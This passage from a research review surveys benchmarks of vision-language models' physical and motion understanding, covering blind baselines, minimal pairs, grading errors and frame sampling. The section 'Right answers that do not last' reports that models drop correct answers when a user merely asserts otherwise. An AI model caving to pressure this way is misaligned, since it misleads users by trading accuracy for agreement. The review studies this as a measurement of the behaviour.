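General visual skill appears to carry over less to physical understanding than to spatial reasoning. Cavada and colleagues compared the NewtPhys results of 41 VLMs with their average scores on eight common benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for both spatial reasoning and viewpoint, but 0.36 for mechanics and 0.39 for materials. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.53 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.72, and about 0.06 to 0.60 for 0.36. This is firmer evidence than PhysBench's comparison of 10 models.

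Some of the difference has a statistical cause, though. The best and worst open models differed by only 13 points on materials and 16 on mechanics, compared with 20 to 50 points in the other categories. When all models score within a narrow range close to guessing, chance accounts for more of the variation and any correlation shrinks. The narrow range also means that whatever made the best models better at locating objects improved their physics scores much less.

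#### What the vision encoders contain

NewtPhys also tests vision encoders separately from language models. Cavada and colleagues took ten pretrained vision models and, without changing them, trained a small decoder on the vectors of each. The decoder works like a probe, except that it has to produce a map of the scene showing where a collision is taking place, the direction and strength of gravity, and how each point moves.

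How an encoder was trained matters a great deal, but the differences follow no obvious rule. On collisions, where a perfect score is 100, DINO, which learned from images without labels or text, scored 56.5. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, came close at 53.9. SigLIP also trained on captions, yet it scored 40.9, and its error on the direction of gravity was almost four times as large as CLIP's. Training on captions therefore does not by itself remove this physical information. The researchers suspect that the training data explains the gap between CLIP and SigLIP, but call this highly speculative.

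In most of the videos, gravity has its normal strength and its direction depends only on the camera's tilt, so a decoder can predict gravity from the position of the floor, without any information about motion. The researchers therefore made further videos in which gravity ranged from a tenth of its normal strength to about twice normal. The decoders still got the direction right about as often, but their errors on strength rose sharply, from 14.9 to 33.3 for DINO. Cavada and colleagues conclude that the decoders had fitted to Earth's gravity. This is a fault in the decoders, which were never trained on videos where the speed of fall mattered. The encoder's vectors may still contain that speed, but testing this would require a decoder trained on varied gravity.

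### Calculating with what a video shows

Multiple-choice questions don't show whether a model could produce a physical quantity on its own. In *TriPhysBench*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with 410 questions about 200 videos of real events, from bicycle repairs to a marble on a curved track. Answering them requires getting quantities from the video, looking up properties that the video does not show, and combining them. The models could search the web and run Python code, so missing facts and bad arithmetic should not have held them back much.

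The best of six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.504, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.444. These scores are averages of partial credit, so 0.504 does not mean that half the answers were right.

A second AI model graded the written solutions. On questions that relied on measurements of people's movements, it gave GPT-5.5 0.93 out of 1 for choosing a suitable formula but only 0.42 for identifying the right quantities and where they come from. Gemini 3.6 Flash received 0.90 and 0.49. For example, a 0.4 kg hand moving at 2 m/s has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of 0.8 joules. A model that uses the right formula but reads the speed as 2.5 m/s gets 1.25 joules, which is 56% too high.

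This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current models don't know the laws and formulas of physics. But poor visual perception may not be the whole problem, because the grade for quantities also falls when a model looks up the wrong mass or confuses which values the question already supplies. Two AI graders also agreed less on this grade than on any other, with a correlation of 0.74.

If the difficulty lies in the video, supplying the observations in words should help. Sun and colleagues do this in one group of questions, which ask the model only to find the missing properties. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.60 on these and 0.43 on the questions based on measured movement. GPT-5.5 gained much less, from 0.43 to 0.46. The two groups use different videos and cover different areas of physics, so the comparison is rough. The researchers also used Gemini 3.6 Flash to describe the videos when they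 built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage.

*OmniFysics* reports a similar contrast for photographs. On the paper's own questions, GPT-5 scored 89.9% at judging whether a description was physically consistent, but 40.3 out of 100 at estimating quantities such as density or friction. GPT-5 also scored only 32.6 on the numerical questions about motion in *QuantiPhy*.

The performance gap between the newest models may be widening. *CaveBench* (November 2026) tests abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 82.5% on its four dynamics set-ups, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 42.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on electromagnetism and optics than on dynamics. The scores for single set-ups all come in steps of ten points, which suggests about ten trials each, so only large differences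 are informative. Models had also already done fairly well at explaining events in PhysVista, and a high score on CaveBench need not carry over to prediction.

### When the model has to act

Chow and colleagues built PhysBench with robots in mind, but a robot can fail at a task even when the model predicts the physics correctly. If it knocks over a cup, the model may have mispredicted how the cup would tip, or it may have predicted this correctly and moved the gripper a centimetre too far. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

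In robot-control tests from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for robots with two arms, but only 11.1% on LIBERO-GeoMotion. The RoboTwin score suggests that the model can control a robot. Poor physical prediction may still not be the cause of its failures on LIBERO-GeoMotion, because those tasks may require finer or less familiar movements.

Some tasks in *PhysBrain 1.5* help narrow down the cause because the model only marks a point or draws a path on an image, and no robot has to act on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6 and 83.1 out of 100 on two tests of drawing a path for an object or gripper. It was less reliable at marking the right spot, scoring 65.3 on one pointing test and 76.9 on another that asks for a free place to put something down. A robot that aims at the wrong spot will fail even if it predicts motion well and has a precise arm, so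 poor localisation is a third possible cause.

Models can also fail at physical prediction when they don't have to control any movement. ContPhy, a benchmark of simulated cloth, liquids, ropes and soft objects, includes questions about which floating wall to remove so that a ball drops into a particular pit. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B answered 26.7% of these 90 questions correctly. One example they print has three options, so a random pick would be right about a third of the time. Poor motor control cannot explain the model's low score, because it only has to name a wall. GPT-6 Sol scored 46.7% on prediction in PhysVista, which also involves no motor control. These results make it likely that some robot failures begin with a wrong prediction. To find out how many, researchers could have a conventional controller carry out the model's chosen action exactly and count the failures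 that remain.

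## How far can these benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score overstates a model's physical understanding when the model gets answers right without using the picture or video. A model can also understand the scene and still lose marks, for example by phrasing an answer in a way the scoring software does not accept, so a low score does not always mean that physical understanding is missing.

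### Answering without the video

Peng and colleagues say that PhysBench has biased wording that lets models answer "in a video-blind manner". Suppose a question asks what a sliding block does next, and the options are that it slows down and stops, rises off the table, splits in two or starts to glow. Anyone can answer this without the video. The claim could be tested with a blind baseline, which is the score of a model given only the question and options. Peng and colleagues don't report one for PhysBench, so their claim is plausible but unproven.

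Reviewers for *PhysBench* checked that each question relied on all the material supplied and could not be answered by common sense alone. But GPT-4o helped to write some of the questions, and a reviewer who has just watched a video may not notice how much the wording gives away. Such clues can't have helped GPT-4o much on viewpoint and light, where it did poorly, but they could have contributed more to its 65% on object relationships. If models do exploit the wording, the published scores overstate their ability most in the domains where they score highest.

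In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer the questions in 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks without seeing the video. They gave one model only the answer options and two models the question as well, then compared the results with the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 32 video frames. On 30 benchmarks, the best score without video was within 5 percentage points of the score with video, or beat it. On one of these, VAU-Bench, a model without the video scored 96%, where guessing gives 25%. The problem was worse in newer benchmarks, perhaps because language models now write many of the questions. A small gap doesn't always mean that the questions can be answered without the video, because on a very hard benchmark both scores may be close to guessing.

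Song and colleagues' table of blind scores omits PhysBench, but two other physics benchmarks in it do well, because a model without the video did no better than guessing. It scored 48.7% on IntPhys 2, where guessing gives 50%, and 33.1% on ContPhy, where guessing gives about 40%. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, a 2026 paper on planning physical tasks, reports a similar result for its own benchmark, with blind scores of 22% to 26% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

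QuantiPhy does less well. When Li and colleagues removed the video from 161 of its cases, most models, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only a little lower. Models can get partial credit by guessing from typical sizes and speeds, so flawed wording need not be the reason. A high score without the video therefore shows that the video added little, but the model may have used real knowledge of the world. Song and colleagues' test, which gives models only the answer options, is better at exposing bad wording because a model that hasn't seen the question has no physical problem to solve.

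Blind scores also differ between models, so one model's score is a poor guide to another's. In *PhysAlign* (2026), a benchmark of physics reasoning with images, removing the image lowered accuracy for seven models and raised it for three. GPT-6 Astra lost about 6 points, while the small open model InternVL3.5-8B gained 26.

A question can also require the video but not any information about motion. Song and colleagues shuffled the video frames in 51 benchmarks, and the models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. This suggests that many questions don't depend on the order of events. However, a capable model may work out the original order from the shuffled frames, as Claude Opus 5.5 usually did in PhysVista.

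### What minimal pairs change

Benchmarks can block most shortcuts by using minimal pairs, which are two very similar videos with the same question but different correct answers. In *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer and colleagues (2025) assembled about 55,000 questions from nine sources, including robot recordings and tests of intuitive physics. Each question comes with a minimal pair, and a model earns credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. A model that relies only on cues in the wording will give the same answer twice, so it will get one of the two wrong.

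The table shows how four imaginary models would score on such pairs.

| What the model does | Single videos right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to both videos | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random each time | 50% | 25% |
| Knows 20% of the pairs and guesses the rest | 60% | 40% |
| Knows 40% of the pairs and gives the same answer twice on the rest | 70% | 40% |

The best open model in the study got 40.2% of the pairs right, while people got 92.9%. As the last two rows show, a model with that score might be able to solve 20% of the pairs or 40%, depending on how it answers the ones it can't solve. Its score on single videos would help show which is the case.

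Pair scores are also stricter than ordinary scores. A model that judges 80% of single videos correctly, with its errors spread at random, gets only 64% of pairs right (0.8 × 0.8). The 40.2% here therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 49.5% on PhysBench.

Testing models on pairs of videos helps prevent inflated scores, but it doesn't show why a model fails. The two videos differ in a small detail, and a model may fail because it didn't notice the detail or because it didn't understand what followed from it.

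### Correcting for the most common answer

If most answers to a type of question are the same, a model can beat random guessing by always giving that answer, so random guessing is not always the right baseline. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in GRIP, a benchmark of 100,000 still images. Code draws each image and calculates the answers from the same data, so nobody has to label anything.

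Each image comes with five questions of increasing difficulty. For a stack of blocks, the first asks how many blocks there are. The fourth asks whether the stack will tip and, if so, at which joint. The fifth asks whether it would be stable without the top block. For each type of question, the researchers find the accuracy b of always giving the most common answer. They then correct the model's raw accuracy a in the same way as for guessing on PhysBench, with b in place of 25%:

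adjusted accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

If 70% of the stacks are stable without their top block, a model that always answers "stable" gets a raw score of 70% and an adjusted score of 0%. A model with a raw score of 76% gets an adjusted score of (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.2, or 20%.

Ten leading commercial models scored between 41.3% and 68.9% before the baseline correction, and between 4.8% and 50.7% after it. The researchers correct each type of question separately, so using the average baseline of 34.2% in the formula gives slightly different figures.

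The correction also changes which questions look hard. All ten models had higher raw scores on the fifth question, which involves imagining a changed scene, than on the fourth, which involves analysing the one shown. But always giving the most common answer scores 41.4% on the fifth question and 27.5% on the fourth. After the correction, only three of the ten models scored higher on the fifth than on the fourth.

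The adjusted score measures how far a model beats an unusually well-informed guesser, because its baseline comes from the answer key, which the model has never seen. A model that guesses blindly would usually score below zero, so an adjusted score of 4.8% doesn't mean that a model understands only 5% of the material.

GRIP gives little support to the idea that physics is a special weakness of vision-language models. Of its nine groups of questions, models had the highest average raw score on the "physical" group (62.8%) and the lowest on the group about connections and routes (39.5%). However, the physical group includes reading clocks and gauges as well as questions about stacks, gears and thrown objects, and all of its images are still.

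### Right answers that do not last

In most benchmarks, models answer each question once. Jawaid and colleagues also challenged the models' answers without offering any evidence. Sometimes they asserted a different answer, such as "Actually the answer is 5", and sometimes they only expressed doubt. As a control, they sometimes just asked for a final answer. They call a change from a correct answer to a wrong one *capitulation*.

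This separates two kinds of failure. *Rule absence* means that a model can't work out the relationship. *Rule fragility* means that it gives the right answer but abandons it under pressure. After subtracting the changes in the control, capitulation ranged from 6.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 72.8 for Thinking Machines' Inkling. Accuracy did not predict capitulation well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same raw accuracy, 54.4% and 54.2%, but capitulation rates of 37.9 and 66.4 points.

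Models that keep their answers when challenged sometimes keep wrong ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up few correct answers, but when the models were wrong and the challenge supplied the correct answer, it accepted the correction least often. Grok 4.6 gave up nearly as few correct answers and accepted more corrections, which is the better combination.

It is less clear whether the abandoned answers rested on a physical rule. Some were probably lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping. Claude Sonnet 5 also abandoned 71% of its correct answers to the easiest questions, such as the number of blocks, and about the same share on the hardest, which looks like a general tendency to defer to the user. Grok 4.6's results are closer to what we would expect from a fragile rule. It abandoned 2% of its correct answers to the easiest questions and 26% on those about a changed scene.

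### Why a score can be too low

A model can't describe a collision that happened between two sampled frames. When Song and colleagues shifted the sampling times, the model changed its answer in 108 of the 1,103 failures they checked. Sharper frames improved Qwen3-VL-8B's scores clearly more than extra frames did on 11 benchmarks, and only 3 showed the reverse. Small objects may therefore be a bigger problem than missing moments on many tests.

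Testing models under different conditions can also distort comparisons between them. On PhysBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models given merged frames, which may partly explain why it scored 38.1% against GPT-4o's 49.5%. GRIP's results may understate what current models can do, because Jawaid and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with step-by-step reasoning turned off and most of the other leading models with it set to low.

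Strict answer formats also lower scores. One open model, Chat-UniVi-13B, scored 10.4% on PhysBench, where random guessing gives 25%. Lack of knowledge alone can't easily explain a score so far below chance, so the scoring software probably couldn't parse many of the model's answers. In GRIP, a second check for correct answers in unexpected wording raised every model's score but didn't change the models' ranking.

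The most extreme example of an unreliable score comes from written physics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. On a sample of PHYBench, a text-only test unrelated to PhysBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after they fixed the grading and removed flawed questions. In one problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). This equals the answer key's √6P/18, but the grading software awarded no credit.

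Removing questions explains little of that rise. The physicists dropped 13 of 100 questions, and even if GPT-5.6 Sol had got all 13 wrong, dropping them would have raised its score only to about 30%. However, the physicists reviewed only answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that the software had accepted. The result weakens the claim that models lack textbook physics, but it doesn't show that they can read motion from a video.

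Ambiguous questions are also a problem, because a model can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. In the three PHYBench-style tests that Ansari and colleagues drew from public sources, the physicists blamed the grader or the question in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four. No comparable expert review exists for the video benchmarks discussed here, so the share of faulty questions in them is unknown.

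### How well people do

A gap in physical understanding is usually a gap between models and people, and human scores vary as much as model scores.

| Benchmark | Human score | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 96.4% | Judged whether an event was possible (majority of three people) |
| PhysBench | 95.9% | Answered four-option questions |
| Minimal Video Pairs | 92.9% | Got both videos of a pair right |
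| Physion | 74.2% | Predicted whether two objects would touch |
| QuantiPhy | 55.6 out of 100 | Estimated sizes, speeds and accelerations by eye |
| Video-Index | 55.0% | Answered some of the hardest questions from 76 benchmarks |

People judge whole events very well but do much worse when they must give a number or predict a close outcome. A model score of 50% can therefore be far below human performance on one test and close to it on another.

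The three-person majority vote in IntPhys 2 also raises the human score, because it cancels some individual mistakes. If each person is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). For a majority score of 96.4%, p is about 89%. People tend to misjudge the same difficult videos, so the individual score is probably between 89% and 96.4%.

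Models can also outscore people, depending on how they view the video. Song and colleagues chose 840 difficult questions for Video-Index, about a quarter of them on spatial and physical topics. On those, people scored 56%. Claude Opus 5 scored 47% when given a fixed set of frames and 69% when it could use tools to crop, zoom and choose frames.

### Checks for a claimed physics gap

Before accepting that a low score reveals a gap in physical understanding, a reader can ask:

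- How does the same model score without the video? If the claim concerns motion, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* also recommends tests with a single frame and with shuffled frames.
- What would a model score by always giving the most common answer to each type of question? For minimal pairs, does the score count single items or whole pairs?
- Do the frames show the event clearly, and does the video contain enough information to determine the answer?
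- Did each model receive the same frames, and could it reason at length before answering?
- Is the score below what guessing would give? If so, the answers may be in a form that the software can't read.
- Has an expert checked a sample of the answers, including some that were marked right?
- Did people answer the same questions from the same frames, and is the human score an average or a majority vote?
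- Is the difference large enough to matter? Reordering the options alone moved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by a median of 5 points between its best and worst runs.

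## Do models fail because they misperceive the scene?

One explanation is that a VLM loses information about motion before any reasoning starts. The software may skip the frames that show an event, or the vision encoder may not register small changes between the remaining frames. The model could then fail even if it had learned how gravity and friction work, because it would lack the information needed to apply that knowledge. PhysBench's error analysis fits this explanation, since perception errors were the most common type for all three models.

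If models fail because they misperceive the scene, they should fail even when a question asks only which way something moved. Their scores should rise when they see more of the motion, and a model that perceives a scene correctly should usually predict the outcome correctly.

### What happens between frames

An object that falls from rest through a height h lands after

t = √(2h / g)

where g is 9.8 m/s². From 1 m, that is √(2 / 9.8), or about 0.45 seconds. At one frame per second, a fall that starts at a random moment has a 55% chance of fitting entirely between two frames. Otherwise a single frame catches the object in the air.

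| Frames per second | Frames that show the fall | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (55% of cases) or 1 | A position at most |
| 2 | 0 (10%) or 1 | A position at most |
| 5 | 2 (74%) or 3 | Average speed, and sometimes acceleration |
| 10 | 4 or 5 | Speed and acceleration |

The frames before and after the fall still show the object on the shelf and then on the floor, so a model can infer that it fell. The frames don't show how fast it fell or whether it hit something on the way.

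Even at 24 frames per second, the usual rate for film, small, fast objects can move a long way between frames relative to their size. *The Latent Clock* (2026), a paper on collisions in generated video, calculates that a table-tennis ball dropped from 1 m can move 4.6 times its own diameter from one frame to the next.

Sampling too few frames can also hide repeated events. If a lamp flashes once per second and the software takes one frame per second, the lamp looks the same in every frame. Following a regular cycle takes more than two frames per cycle, so an event that happens twice a second requires more than four frames per second. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) reports that video models' counts break down at about two events per second. Either sparse sampling or trouble keeping count could explain this result.

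Most models sample video at one frame per second by default, according to *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but this is beginning to change. In September 2026, Google launched an option for three Gemini Flash models that replaces the fixed rate, according to Agentpedia (2026), a guide for developers. With this option, the model helps decide which parts of a video to examine more closely. Google says this improves accuracy by up to 7%.

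### Do more frames help?

TimeBlind tests whether models detect differences in motion when everything else stays the same. Each of its 600 items has two short videos with the same people, objects and background. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the correct answer to each differs between the videos. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random guessing achieves 6.3% of the time.

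| Model | 1 frame per second | 5 frames per second | 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

On TimeBlind, sampling five frames per second instead of one raises the scores of three of the four models by 5 to 9 points, so sparse sampling accounts for some of their errors. But the extra frames close only 8 points of the 50-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and people, who score 98.2%. They might close more of the gap for events as fast as a fall, because many TimeBlind videos show slower human actions.

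The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the models. Li, Zhao and colleagues list the same human score at all three frame rates, which suggests that people watched normal video throughout. Nobody knows how well they would have done at one frame per second.

Results are weakest on questions about how an event unfolds, which cover speed, direction, duration and force. GPT-5 answers 32.4% of these correctly, compared with 58.3% of questions about which event took place. Shuffling the frames cut GPT-5's overall score from 46.3% to 3.0%, so it does use their order when it succeeds.

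It's less obvious why all four models do worse at ten frames per second than at five. One explanation is that near-identical frames overload the model with visual tokens. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) favours this explanation for a similar pattern, in which scores peaked at around five frames per second and fell at 15 to 25.

Simple arithmetic suggests another possible cause. If each estimated position has an independent error of typical size σ, the finite-difference formula turns it into an error in acceleration of

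√6 × σ / Δt²

If a model estimates acceleration by comparing only neighbouring frames, a position error of 1 cm typically produces an acceleration error of 0.6 m/s² at five frames per second, 2.4 m/s² at ten and 22 m/s² at thirty, which is more than twice the acceleration due to gravity. Denser video therefore makes its estimates noisier, although fitting a curve through many frames can avoid this. TimeBlind doesn't test acceleration estimates, so this could be only part of the explanation for its results.

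In other experiments, frame rate had little effect. In *Video Action Differencing* (2025), which asks how two performances of the same action differ, scores varied little between one and eight frames per second, except that Gemini lost about 5 points at the lowest rate. On the spatial questions in *SAW-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.6% at one frame per second and 49.3% at six. *PhyGround* (2026) found no steady trend between one and eight frames per second when models judged the physics of generated videos, though it warns that even four frames per second can miss fast events.

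Flat results like these are weak evidence against the perception account if the questions never required models to see fast motion. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) makes this criticism of existing video benchmarks. *Physion-Eval* (2026) provides stronger evidence because many of the physical glitches in its generated videos are obvious to people. It scores models by the share of faulty videos they catch minus the share of glitch-free videos they wrongly flag, so guessing gives 0% and perfect judgement gives 100%. GPT-5.2 scored between 1.5% and 3.2% whether it received 12, 24 or 48 frames.

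Models also have trouble judging speed even when they receive every frame. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) asked them how many frames of a video correspond to one second of real time, which a viewer has to judge to recognise slow motion. All the VLMs failed badly, even when they received 128 consecutive frames as separate images. A model that can't judge the time scale can't tell a fall at normal speed from one slowed to half speed.

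### Tests of motion alone

Missing frames cannot explain models' errors on the simplest motion test, because any two frames are enough to answer it. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models a single coloured shape moving left, right, up or down across a plain background. The models were generally good at recognising the object's appearance, but many identified its direction barely more often than the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.6%, GPT-4o 46.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1%. The best general model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 69.5%, but only about 51% with cut-out pictures of real objects.

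Lee and colleagues also found that probes could read the direction of motion from LLaVA-Video's internal vectors, which complicates what looks like strong support for the perception account. A wrong answer about motion therefore doesn't prove that the information never reached the model.

Another test, *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), hides words, objects and scenes in moving black-and-white speckles so that they are visible only through motion. For a word, the speckles inside the letters drift one way and those outside drift the other way. A single frame looks like random noise. People identified the hidden content in 98% of the 451 videos, while every VLM tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

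People's accuracy on this test rose with frame rate, from 0% at one frame per second to 12.8% at five, 59.4% at ten and 95.0% at twenty. Four VLMs stayed at 0% at every rate up to thirty, so more frames alone did not help them. When the researchers used a standard computer-vision method to calculate how the speckles moved and drew the resulting outlines onto the frames, GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%. It could often recognise the shapes once other software had converted the motion into a picture.

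Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack a mechanism for extracting patterns from change over time, but their test may exaggerate the problem. The speckles are only one to three pixels wide, so a model that shrinks the frames before encoding them could blur away the signal they carry, whereas a falling cup would remain visible.

The evidence on temporal order is more mixed. A video of a door opening shows the door closing when played in reverse. *ArrowGEV* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still located the "opening" in many such reversed videos. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) likewise found that models struggled with the direction of time. But people make mistakes too. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people misjudged 39% of reversed clips and 9% of normal ones.

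Newer models have improved. In PhysVista, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol put most shuffled sequences in the right order. None of the tests of single moving shapes, speckles or reversed events described above included either model, so findings from 2025 about severe blindness to motion may no longer hold for the best models. However, PhysVista's tasks don't require models to judge speed precisely.

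### When a model recognises the scene but still gets the answer wrong

The perception account also implies that correct perception should lead to correct predictions. To test this, researchers ask a model what is in a video, then check whether it is more likely to answer a harder question correctly when it gets the first answers right.

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on EscherVerse, a benchmark of 8,000 questions about real videos. The questions cover moving objects, viewpoints, hidden objects, changes of shape, predictions and the goals behind people's actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 57.3%, while people averaged 90.6%.

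The researchers paired 200 of these questions with simpler ones about something a model has to recognise first, such as whether an object is present, what action takes place or how two things relate to each other. Both questions in a pair used the same 16 frames. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the simpler questions correctly, which was 32.5 to 50.5 points above their scores on the linked questions. These six usually recognised what they needed but still failed the linked question. The exception, the small Qwen3-VL-2B, scored 40.5% on the simpler questions and 38.0% on the linked ones, so recognition itself still seems to be its main obstacle.

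Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They designed the main benchmark to be hard, with wrong options based on typical spatial mistakes, while the simpler questions only tested recognition. A model can also recognise a golf ball and a hole in the same 16 frames without being able to tell how fast the ball is rolling.

#### What the errors looked like

Gu and colleagues also sorted 300 wrong answers from three models by main cause. Two people classified each answer without knowing which model had given it, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed in 79% of cases.

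| Main cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Linking events to the right place and time | 28.8% |
| Viewpoint or frame of reference | 23.7% |
| Physical prediction | 14.2% |
| Perception or recognition | 12.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 9.6% |
| Linking an action to its goal | 7.4% |
| Answer format | 4.1% |

The share of errors attributed to perception depends far more on how perception is defined than on any plausible disagreement between the people sorting the errors. The perception category alone accounts for only one error in eight. The largest category covers cases in which a model loses track of where or when something happened, which many researchers would also call a failure of perception. Including it raises the share to 41%, and adding viewpoint errors raises it to 65%.

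#### What training changed

The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on three sets of 1,409 examples each, keeping the frames, question formats and amount of training the same. The first set focused on people's intentions, the second focused on physical dynamics, and the third was a random mixture.

| Training set | Score on intention questions | Score on dynamics questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 37.7% |
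| Intentions | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| Dynamics | 54.5% | 43.6% |
| Random mixture | 52.2% | 41.8% |

Each focused set helped most with its own type of question. The model saw no additional frames, so the 6-point gain on dynamics must come from making better use of the same video. The result doesn't show whether the model learned to follow moving objects more closely, to reason about them better, or both. Training on the random mixture produced about two thirds of that gain, and with only two training runs per set, the advantage of the dynamics examples over the mixture could be due to chance.

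#### Predicting contact on Physion

Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Does Physics Knowledge Emerge in Frontier Models?*, looked for the same link in simulated videos. They used Physion, whose clips stop before two objects may touch, and its successor Physion++, where the outcome can depend on properties a still image doesn't show, such as mass or elasticity.

For each clip, the researchers added true/false questions about the scene. Three checked perception by asking whether the moving object, its target and any obstacle were present, including details such as a hole in a wall. Two more checked simple physics, such as which way a cone would move next or whether a wall stopped it.

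GPT-4o scored 56.0% on the 995 clips where it passed all three perception checks and 54.4% on the 1,115 where it didn't. If failing to notice the objects covered by these checks were the only obstacle, it would have scored 100% on the first group and about 50%, by guessing, on the second. With this many clips, chance alone can shift the difference by about 4 points either way, so passing may help a little, but by nothing close to 50 points.

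The physics checks produced a larger difference for one model, OpenAI's o1, which predicted 60.1% of outcomes correctly when it passed both and 48.6% when it failed at least one. Following the motion may therefore matter more than noticing the objects, although some agreement between the two answers is to be expected, because asking whether a wall stopped the cone is close to asking for the outcome itself. Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse on clips where it passed the physics checks.

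Bagdonaviciute and Vineet also let the models watch clips to the end, where they could see whether the objects touched, so the question required no prediction. Accuracy was still low, and even the strongest models did little better than guessing. This result fits the perception account better than the small effect of the object checks does. The models could name the cone and the mat but still fail to report that one reached the other.

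A similar comparison used 100 videos from CLEVRER, a set of simulated collisions between simple objects. CLEVRER's questions cover what the video shows, what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-4o answered 59.1% of the descriptive questions correctly on videos where it got the "what if" questions right, and 54.1% where it got them wrong. For o1, the figures were 56.3% and 58.0%. The groups with correct "what if" answers contained only 16 and 21 videos, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two abilities.

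#### Filtering out misperceived scenes

Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, used a stricter filter, keeping only the scenes for which every model answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. They then checked how well four models predicted what would happen. With the filter, accuracy on collisions changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 points, while accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.0 points on sliding objects and 1.5 to 3.6 points on falling objects. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the physical knowledge to simulate how objects interact.

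The results show that errors on those perception questions were not the main obstacle, but the models may still not have measured the scene well enough to predict what would happen. A model can correctly choose "the red ball is faster" from a list of options without a usable estimate of either ball's speed.

In PhysVista, Peng and colleagues found that some models ranked high at describing the state of a scene but lower at causal reasoning. They also conclude that misperception alone cannot explain the failures. However, rankings are indirect evidence, because a model can be unusually good at describing a layout and still poor at following movement.

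### Recognising objects versus measuring motion

The strongest recent evidence for the perception account comes from tests on much newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2%. Of the wrong answers from all 18 models, 73% were visual perception errors. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%.

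An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these causes. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, it assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and classified 72% of the errors as perception errors. The result is therefore fairly stable, although two AI judges could share a bias.

Longer reasoning did little to fix the visual errors. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model got all of them right on four tries each. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. We would expect this if many visual errors arise before the reasoning begins, since more reasoning can't recover visual information the model failed to take in.

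*HumanSightBench* (2026) points the same way, with consistent weaknesses across 2,876 perception questions that people find easy, including some on visual tracking.

The 73% figure is weak evidence about physical prediction, however. *Humanity's First Exam* has no videos, and only 16 of its questions fall under commonsense and physical reasoning, so prediction errors had few chances to appear. It also includes only questions that some model had already got wrong, and 316 of the 544 include an image. The mix of errors would change with a different set of questions.

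More importantly, the studies count different things as perception.

| Study | What counts as perception | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdonaviciute and Vineet | Noticing the moving object, the target and any obstacle | Passing the checks barely improves prediction |
| Gu and colleagues | Recognising objects, actions and simple relations | Most models do this far better than they answer the linked questions |
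| Kelly and colleagues | Also positions, directions, paths and counts in still images | 73% of wrong answers are perception errors |

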